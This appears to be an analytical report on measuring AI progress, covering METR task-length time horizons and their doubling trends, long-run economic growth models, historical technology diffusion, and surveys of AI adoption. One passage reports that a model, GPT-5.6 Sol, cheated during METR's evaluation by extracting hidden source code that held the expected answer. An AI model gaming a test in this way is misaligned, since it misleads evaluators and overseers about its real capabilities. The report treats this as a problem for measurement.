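Here p is the chance of success, t the task's length, and σ the same S-curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. That index infers a test's difficulty from the AI models' own scores, whereas METR takes it from the human times. The fit supplies h and β for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon at any other success rate p is

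h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). For example, a hypothetical model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.86 has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. It would complete about 36% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

Real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls a large gap. Under the simplest explanation of failure, a model has the same chance of going wrong in every minute's worth of human work, and its 80% horizon would be only about three times shorter than its 50% horizon (0.32 times as long).

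Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates. The horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240), rising from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any one model's horizon, because a batch of unusually hard tasks would lower every model's horizon together and so affect the slope less.

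### The series and its windows

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks and more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer as the previous version. These are some of the re-estimated horizons.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min |
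| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min | 170–729 min |

The doubling time depends heavily on the period used to estimate it. Kwa and colleagues asked when the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours (10,020 minutes). Reaching it from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would require a 31-fold increase, or log₂(10,020 / 320) = 4.97 doublings.

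| Window starts | Doubling time | From 320 minutes to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | about 975 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | about 650 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | about 440 days | February 2027 |

The dates are calculated by counting forward from Opus 4.5's release and are not a forecast. Choosing a different first year for the window can move them by almost a year and a half. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the 2019 and 2023 lines in the same way, up to a working year of 2,000 hours, and also calls its dates an extrapolation. The error bands around its dates come from resampling the models and leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

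The new task suite also shortened the measured doubling time by about a fifth. On the old suite, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The change of suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR considers the new suite an improvement, but says that it probably measures a slightly different trend. The 2019 row also mixes results from the two suites, because METR kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

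### Running out of long tasks

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take eight hours or more. The lengths of the rest are estimates, which can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated the size of this noise. About 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. Since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

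According to the same note, METR corrected a mistake that month. Its software had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow and overstated the strongest models' 50% horizons. The correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so the January values for the newest models are somewhat too high. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one to two months of growth.

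The corrected horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With so few long tasks, the estimate depends on results that should barely affect it. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails trivial tasks, which is nearly impossible under the S-curve model, so the fit to the real data flattens the whole curve to accommodate those failures, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering problems on which Opus 4.6 had done very well.

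*How to game the METR plot* had raised a related objection to the original suite, which had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks and none of the two- to four-hour tasks, and the fitted S-curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. METR has since tried other curves, including some that assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, these change the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two, much less than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

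No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depends on how METR scores the attempts in which it cheated.

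| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The lowest and highest differ by 4.6 doublings, which is more than 13 months of growth even at the fastest rate. If newer models cheat more often, the scoring rule also affects the slope of the trend.

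On 20 November 2026, METR published results from an extended set of tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The post's title describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

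These figures allow a rough check on the three windows. Astra came out about 283 days after Claude Opus 4.5. Starting from 320 minutes, doubling times of 88.6, 130.8 and 196.5 days would give horizons of 49, 24 and 14 hours by then. A 40-hour working week is closest to the 49-hour horizon, which comes from the shortest doubling time. But "about a working week" is a loose figure from the press, and it is based on different tasks from the 320-minute figure.

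### Human time and difficulty for AI

Forecasters who extend the horizon trend assume that human time explains nearly all of what makes a task hard for AI. Across the original suite, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in models' average success, but tasks of similar length can still differ greatly in difficulty for a single model. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

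METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and estimated how difficulty varies with human time from the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Their model also predicted held-out results better than one that assumed a straight line.

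They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding implies that the chart overstates real improvement in the fast windows. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, and GPT-4o still had only five or six in May 2024, so both of the shorter windows start near the bottom of the easy stretch, which the leading models then crossed. This can't fully explain the fast growth, because from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, both well past 30 minutes, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, a doubling every 113 days.

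People also differ in how long they take to do the same task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors working on issues in METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of work by a newcomer, which might take someone who knows the code 7 to 24 minutes.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of its peers. A constant bias in these testers' speed would hardly affect the doubling time, but METR has too few timed attempts at long tasks to rule out a bias that grows with task length.

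### Tidy tasks and real work

Transformer also calls the tasks contrived. Most jobs are less tidy than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and an automatic score and need no knowledge of earlier conversations or a company's code. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or its environment changed while the model worked. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but success improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. METR later found that models' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. So the evidence supports the objection more as a criticism of the horizon's level than of its growth.

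Data from actual work have since become available. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve through the midpoints of the two ranges (on a logarithmic scale) gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October figure is less than a fifth of what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. The growth rate is closer to METR's, with the 50% horizon doubling about every five months, but the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough at best, because each month's curve rests on only two data points and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data.

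Naam reaches a similar conclusion about the 80% horizon in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that on OpenAI's own work the horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extensions of METR's chart predict, and he argues that the test results are badly misleading about both current capability and its growth. He seems to be right about current capability. OpenAI's figures on growth are harder to interpret, because researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. The success rate also varied with the kind of work: it was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

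METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks measured performance at only one date, so there is not yet a past rate of progress in judgement to compare with the rate for software.

### Exponential growth or a curve that levels off

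In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that a curve that levels off fits the data at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons, in minutes, of 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so according to this fit, growth had already begun to slow. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

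The two fits minimise different errors, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so missing GPT-4's horizon by a factor of two counts as much as missing GPT-5's by a factor of two. The other fit uses minutes, so the GPT-5 error counts far more than the GPT-4 error, and the last few models almost entirely determine the curve.

An S-curve of this kind also has a ceiling, at twice its height on the date when it is steepest. On the paper's suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 in July, so the ceiling would have to be around 200 minutes. The paper is dated 9 February 2026, and eleven days later METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with an interval whose lower end, 5.3 hours, is well above that ceiling.

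Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning that developers added from late 2024. They estimate that the base-model curve is steepest in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. They also show that a product of many staggered S-curves looks roughly exponential until the last one levels off. If this model is right, the trend will continue only as long as developers keep finding new techniques, and no one can tell from past horizons whether they will.

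METR replies that it has seen no slowing in the data, and that an S-curve fitted only to its early part can give very different ceilings after small changes in the data. In METR's original paper, an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November does not support a slowdown in 2026. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make their own forecast, and that point still holds although their simpler curve failed.

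### Cost as an alternative measure

A time horizon leaves out what it costs to run the model. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, one of the method's co-authors, discusses whether AI progress has come from spending more on running the models. One proposal for dealing with this is to track the combined human and AI cost of getting a task done. If a person checks the AI's work and redoes it when it is wrong, the expected cost is

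cost of the AI's attempt + cost of checking + (1 − p) × cost of a person doing the task

Suppose a task takes a person four hours at $100 an hour, and an AI model with a 50% time horizon of four hours attempts it for $20. A person then checks the result and redoes the task if the model failed. If checking takes half an hour, the expected cost is $20 + $50 + 0.5 × $400 = $270, about a third less than the $400 for a person alone. If checking takes two hours, the expected cost rises to $420, more than for a person alone, even though the model's time horizon is the same.

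Tracking this cost for a fixed set of tasks over several years would give a historical rate that reflects reliability, the price of AI and the need for supervision. Cheating would also inflate the results less, provided the checker noticed it. But the measure requires records of checking time, which automatically scored test suites don't produce, and it changes with wages and AI companies' profit margins even if the models stay the same.

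The AI's part of the cost is no longer small. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. At the example's rate of $100 an hour, that would pay for 24 hours of human work.

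## The economic record of earlier technologies

Test scores, time horizons and the cost of a finished task describe what AI systems can do, but not how much the economy changes as a result. AI's own economic record is only a few years long, so forecasters use earlier technologies as benchmarks for how large a transition can get and how long an invention takes to raise output.

### How large a transition can be

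The most ambitious comparison is with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as either revolution. Karnofsky chose these two because he considered them the most significant developments in history. New technologies and ideas seem to have driven both, and both happened within roughly the last 10,000 years, so he thought it a mistake to dismiss a third as unprecedented.

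That definition leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI would probably qualify if it could do, unaided, all the work of the scientists who develop some technology that then drives such a transition. It would also probably qualify if it could do the jobs that accounted for over half of the world's wages in 2016, at about the cost of employing people. A third way to qualify is for an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to drive a transition itself. The wage condition is the closest to a usable forecasting target, but wage statistics alone couldn't show whether it had been met, because it concerns what AI could do, not what employers use it for. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2036.

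Open Philanthropy later found that most people misunderstood the definition, perhaps because it sounds like talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. Some historians find the benchmark unclear, and Mokyr reports in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution* a growing number of complaints that the term "Industrial Revolution" is too vague.

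In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser tried to measure the change with six indicators running from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, output per person, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. Output per person stayed between about $90 and $200 (in 1990 international dollars) until 1800, then rose to $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Average life expectancy may have varied by five years before industrialisation, and it has risen by about 36 years since. For comparison, a cure for every cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed almost 10% of the world's population, but it had no lasting effect on the trend in any of the six indicators.

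The flat part of these lines is less certain than it looks. For life expectancy, Muehlhauser drew a slowly rising line to represent historians' view that it stayed between 25 and 30 years. His democracy data begin in 1800, so he counts every earlier year as zero. His figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West. He found no usable long-term record of happiness or social ties.

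Technology can improve while income per person stays flat. Before industrialisation, population tended to grow until it had absorbed any gain in output, a point by the journalist Matthew Yglesias that DeLong quotes in *The False Calm Before Steam*. A transition can also look like progress on one indicator and decline on another. Quality of life may have fallen noticeably with the rise of agriculture, according to a guess in a Cold Takes post, although farming eventually supported far more people. A forecast of change "comparable to the agricultural revolution" therefore needs to specify whether it refers to total output, living standards or something else.

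*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) divides transformative AI into three levels. All three require change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it.

| Level | What changes | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, with a broad rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
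| Radically transformative | The main measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's transformative AI belongs in the bottom row, so two forecasters who define "transformative AI" differently can give dates decades apart without disagreeing. The middle row, general purpose technologies, offers more history to learn from. These technologies start with much room for improvement, spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list five clusters of them since 1770, from steam power to computers and the internet. They find no clear evidence that any single technology has caused a change of the radical kind.

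### Hanson's growth modes

Total world output gives a longer record than any single technology. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes two million years of it as three modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry), each with its own constant doubling time. He joins an old mode with output x to a new one with output y by the formula

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

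where a larger a makes the changeover more sudden. The doubling times below come from a version that Hanson revised in May 2000, and the last column follows from them.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152× |
| Farming | 909 years | 246× |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144× |

If another growth mode were faster than industry by any of these factors, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's estimate changed several times. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) gave a doubling time between one month and four years, and by December 2000 he was writing of a doubling time of days. A later post on Overcoming Bias, *Testing My Growth Model*, has the economy doubling every month or faster, after a change that takes less than five years and comes within about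 a century.

The similarity of the three speed-ups is less impressive than it seems, because one of them compares brain size with economic output. The 6.3-year doubling time is also an inference, since the world economy has never grown that fast. It comes from a fit in which industry takes over very gradually and reaches half of the total only in 2020. The fit puts growth that year at about 5.5%, midway between the two modes' rates, which would double output every 12 or 13 years. World output actually took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Applying the farming and industry speed-ups to the 15-year doubling time in Hanson's simpler model gives a doubling time of three to five weeks for the next mode.

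The timing is weaker still. In Hanson's preferred version, if industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting, a new growth mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when he wrote.

### Roodman's equation

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaces the separate modes with one rule, in which growth depends on the size of the economy:

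growth rate of y = s · y^B

Here y is world output and s is a constant. Roodman also includes a small depreciation term and random shocks. Growth is exponential if B is zero and speeds up as output rises if B is above zero. It speeds up because a larger economy produces more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once. Roodman's preferred estimate, from data since 10,000 BCE, is B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, which means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

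Without the shocks, the solution is

y = [s · B · (T − t)]^(−1/B)

which goes to infinity at a finite date T. In Roodman's fit the median date is 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the chance that output never explodes is about 10^−69. He doesn't take infinite output literally. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Output might rise enormously, with AI as the most plausible cause, or it might collapse. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the approach to infinity turned into a crash.

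Growth was faster than the model predicts in the nineteenth century and has been increasingly slower than it predicts since 1960. Ignoring shocks, the model's growth rate equals 1 / [B · (T − t)], so output should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, 28 years before the median date. Output actually doubled in 19 years, which is growth of about 3.6% a year.

As a result, the predicted explosion date keeps moving. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median was 2031, and adding 19 more years of data pushed it back by 16 years. With an alternative output series, also ending in 2000, the median was 2022, which has passed. The best curve of this type in Hanson's paper reached infinity in 2004. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made the first such fit in 1960, using population, and got Friday 13 November 2026, but world population growth has been slowing since the late 1960s.

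### How good the early data are

The case for acceleration over thousands of years depends on early population and income figures that nobody measured at the time. Roodman took his ancient population numbers mainly from a 1978 compilation and assumed an income of $400 a head in 10,000 BCE. Where he lacked income figures before 1500, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. In his series, income therefore drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised average incomes in Europe. He uses an uncertainty range for population of ±25% in 1700, ±75% in the year 1 and ±100% in 10,000 BCE.

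Ben Garfinkel, in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, objects that such data are too weak to show that growth accelerated smoothly rather than staying steady for long stretches and jumping at industrialisation. He also finds it implausible that one variable and a few fixed parameters could describe something as varied as ten thousand years of economic life. Roodman replied that Garfinkel's tests reject B = 1, a particular speed of acceleration, but not every B above zero. This is a fair point, since Roodman's own estimate of B is well below one.

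Roodman had also checked how much errors in the data matter. When he lowered every figure in proportion to its uncertainty, the median date moved to 2050, and when he raised them all, it moved to 2043. This check covers early figures that are all too high or all too low. It doesn't cover errors that change the shape of the record, such as those from filling gaps with population data, and Garfinkel disputes the shape.

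The Industrial Revolution can look like a jump or like part of the long-run trend, depending on the analysis. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that it falls almost exactly on the long-run line on a graph of output against doubling time, but calls this analysis very crude. In Roodman's more careful fit, the first century of industrialisation is well above the prediction.

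Research on productivity suggests that growth slows rather than accelerates. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares the usual assumption that productivity grows by a constant percentage with the alternative that it grows by a constant amount. Its statistical method favours the constant amount across countries and periods, even when that alternative is given a low initial probability. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 points a year, it reaches 200 after 50 years and its growth rate has halved to 1%, whereas constant 2% growth would have taken it to 269. In Roodman's notation this is B = −1, meaning that the growth rate falls as the level rises. The two results can both hold because Roodman models the output of the whole world, which includes population growth, over a far longer period. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) also finds that the yearly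 increase itself stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

Past output growth is thus compatible with an economy that doubles every few weeks, one that explodes in the 2040s, and one that slowly decelerates. To choose among them, a forecaster needs a view of what causes growth.

### Explosive growth and Nordhaus's tests

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), proposes that AI could cause explosive growth. He defines this as growth of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30%, world output would double every 2.6 years. For most of history, people produced ideas, the ideas raised output, and the output fed more people, who produced more ideas. This loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI could restore it, because output can be turned into more computers, which could do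 research.

A standard model of research shows what this requires:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, R the amount of research, and c a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. When people do the research, R can't outgrow the population for long. If AI does it and R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes c · A^(λ − β). This is Roodman's equation with B = λ − β, so growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) puts β at around 3 for the US economy when λ is 1, so B would be about −2 and growth would slow as technology advances.

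But some output is also invested in machines. If machines could do all the work in the economy, output would be A times the stock of machines, and reinvesting a fixed share of it would make the stock grow at a rate proportional to A. Any improvement in technology would then raise the growth rate, and research would grow along with the stock of machines. Davidson concludes that economics gives no good reason to rule out explosive growth this century. This conclusion depends on AI replacing nearly all human work, including physical work.

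Suppose people and machines contribute equally to output today, and the stock of machines grows a thousandfold while the number of workers stays the same. If machines are poor substitutes for people (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), output doesn't quite double, because the work that only people can do limits it. If they are good substitutes (an elasticity of 2), output rises 266-fold.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus concluded that information technology is not close to making economic growth explode. His model implies that if information technology were a good enough substitute for everything else, signs would appear well before the explosion. Productivity growth would accelerate, capital would accumulate faster relative to output, and capital's share of income would climb towards 100%. He ran seven tests for such signs, mostly on US data. Five were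 negative. In the other two, the trends were in the predicted direction, but so slow that an explosion would be at least a century away.

These tests are better benchmarks than Roodman's date because anyone can repeat them every year with official statistics, but they can also be falsely reassuring. Nordhaus published before ChatGPT came out, so his data describe computers that mostly helped people work, and anyone who extends their slow trends is assuming that AI will affect the economy at the same pace. If AI became sharply better at substituting for people, the change would show up in capital's share only after firms had adopted it.

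### How long steam, electricity and computers took

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) estimates that until 1830, steam engines, railways and steamships together added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. Their contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, after high-pressure engines had made steam power much cheaper.

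Crafts is among the historians who see industrialisation as gradual. *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* summarises their view that the famous inventions at first affected only a few tiny sectors. Clark (2002), in *Modern Interpretations of the Industrial Revolution*, describes broader advances, in farming and shipping as well as cotton and iron, that more than doubled British productivity. If that took the century to 1860, productivity still grew by little more than 0.7% a year.

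Electricity was faster, but it also took decades. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories by 1900, and that their share took about two more decades to reach half. Factory owners had arranged their machines around a steam engine, which turned shafts and belts throughout the building. Many replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the rest. The big gains came when each machine got its own motor, which let owners build lighter, single-storey factories and lay them out to suit the flow of work. In the 1920s, productivity in American manufacturing grew five percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade, and David attributes about half of that acceleration to electric motors.

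Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel (2000), US productivity growth then rose from 0.33% a year in 1974–1990 to 1.16% in 1996–1999. More than half of that rise came from the industries that made computers and chips, so at first, improvements in making computers raised productivity more than using them in other industries did.

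| Technology | Starting point | Clear productivity gain | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1830, peak in 1850–1870 | 60 years, 80–100 to the peak |
| Electricity | Power stations, about 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers | Microprocessor, 1971 | Late 1990s | About 25 years |

The starting points are debatable, and they matter as much as the end points. If the last delay is counted from the first commercial computers of the early 1950s, it rises to about 45 years, at least as long as electricity's. For AI, a delay of 25 to 40 years gives 2037 to 2052 if counted from AlexNet in 2012, and 2047 to 2062 if counted from ChatGPT in 2022. Someone who believes that delays are shrinking could get a date in the 2020s from the same table. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could spread much faster than electricity did because it runs on existing computers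 and networks.

Part of the delay may be due to mismeasurement. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that firms have to invest heavily in training, software and new ways of working before a general purpose technology pays off. Statisticians count the labour that goes into this investment but miss much of what it creates. If a firm with 100 workers moves ten of them from making goods to redesigning its processes, its measured productivity falls by about 10%, although the ten are building something valuable. When the new processes start to pay off, measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity, because the accounts left out the earlier investment. This dip and climb form the J in the title. Correcting for the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software raised the estimated level of US productivity in 2017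 by 15.9%.

Weak productivity figures in AI's first years are therefore poor evidence that it will have little effect. They aren't evidence of a coming boom either, since a technology that never raises productivity also starts with high spending and low returns. Separate data on what firms spend on training and reorganisation would help distinguish delayed gains from no gains.

### Choosing the reference class

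A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. If AI belongs in the same class as electricity and computers, forecasters can draw fairly definite conclusions from the record. The largest rise in US productivity growth that coincided with computers was about 0.8 percentage points. If AI added that much to the growth of a world economy growing at 3% a year, output would double every 19 years instead of every 23, though the full effect might take decades to arrive. This would be one of the largest economic changes of the century, but still far below Karnofsky's threshold.

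If AI can replace researchers, these cases are a poor guide. Electricity could not automate the design of better dynamos, so improvements depended on human engineers, whose number grew slowly. The closest historical parallels are the long feedback between population and ideas in Roodman's model and the jumps between Hanson's growth modes, but neither gives a reliable rate or date.

Automating part of a project has much less effect than automating all of it. If AI did half of the work in a research project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Forecasters therefore need to know which steps remain, such as laboratory experiments or clinical trials, more than how quickly AI does the others. The delays seen with earlier technologies may also affect some users of AI more than others.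 An AI company can use a new model on its own software within days, while a factory or a hospital has to reorganise, much as factories did for electric motors.

Averaging the two classes gives a misleading forecast. With an 80% chance of 3.8% growth and a 20% chance of 30%, the average is about 9% a year, which neither class predicts. It is more useful to state the two cases separately, each with its probability, and to revise the probabilities with new evidence on how much research still depends on people.

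## Adoption, jobs and harm measured so far

Economists can already compare AI's first years with those of earlier technologies by measuring the same quantity the same number of years after each technology's launch. This works only where similar survey questions or records exist for both periods. US surveys provide such data on adoption and occupations, but records of harm are much patchier.

### How quickly people adopted generative AI

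In the Real-Time Population Survey, a nationwide survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 39% of respondents used generative AI (AI that produces text or images on request) in August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer 20% after three, the earliest point the economists could measure, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the journal version of the study, reports that the share using generative AI was 45% by late 2024.

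The comparison counts from each technology's first mass-market product, and choosing that product is partly a judgment. The Apple II went on sale four years before IBM's PC, and developers could use GPT-3 more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Generative AI took about four years to reach 39% if counted from GPT-3, which makes its lead over the internet much less striking.

The Decoder points out that PCs and the internet also cost more and needed more infrastructure. A PC user in the 1980s had to buy a machine, while a ChatGPT user opens a web page on a device they already own. AI's lead therefore comes partly from the devices and connections that the two older technologies had put in place. The workplace is probably the fairer comparison with the PC, since employers usually paid for the equipment, and AI's lead is smaller there.

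A count of users also does not distinguish people who occasionally try a chatbot from those who work with it all day. In late 2024, 27% of employed people had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 10% had used it every workday. Workers used it during 1% to 7% of all working hours, and respondents reported time savings equal to 1.4% of all working hours. If all of those savings went to the weekly users, they saved an average of about 5% of their working time, or two hours in a 40-hour week.

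AI use has kept growing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts it at 62% of the population in May 2026. Only a quarter of users report using the tools daily, which would be about 15% of the population. The polling firm Verasight found that 64% of American adults had used AI in the month before its survey around the turn of 2026, and calculated that AI spread about twice as fast as television did in the 1950s. Surveys disagree on whether use at work is rising. One shows a fall, while Gallup and the paper's own survey show a continuing rise towards 50%.

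### When the survey question changes

Firms are much less likely than individuals to say they use AI. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The question covered only use "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks such as bookkeeping and marketing, until the bureau widened it in November 2025 to use "in any business function". The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, reports that the share of firms saying they used AI was 10% in September under the old wording and 17.3% under the new one.

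Joining the two series shows a large acceleration, mostly because of the difference in wording. The last figure below, 19.8%, is from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the yearly rates are calculated from the shares.

| Series | Share of firms | Points per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old wording, start of 2024 to September 2025 | 4.6% to 10% | 3.2 | 59% |
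| New wording, November 2025 to May 2026 | 17.3% to 19.8% | 5.5 | 34% |
| The two joined, September 2025 to May 2026 | 10% to 19.8% | 15 | 180% |

The safest approach is to calculate rates within each series, not across the break. Poleg, who runs a dashboard of economic data, plots the two series as separate lines for this reason. Even then, adoption sped up if measured in percentage points and slowed if measured in percentage growth. The new, broader question counts more firms, so the same underlying trend produces a larger rise in percentage points. If it always counts 1.7 times as many firms as the old question, the new rate of 5.5 points equals about 3.2 points in the old units, and the apparent speed-up disappears.

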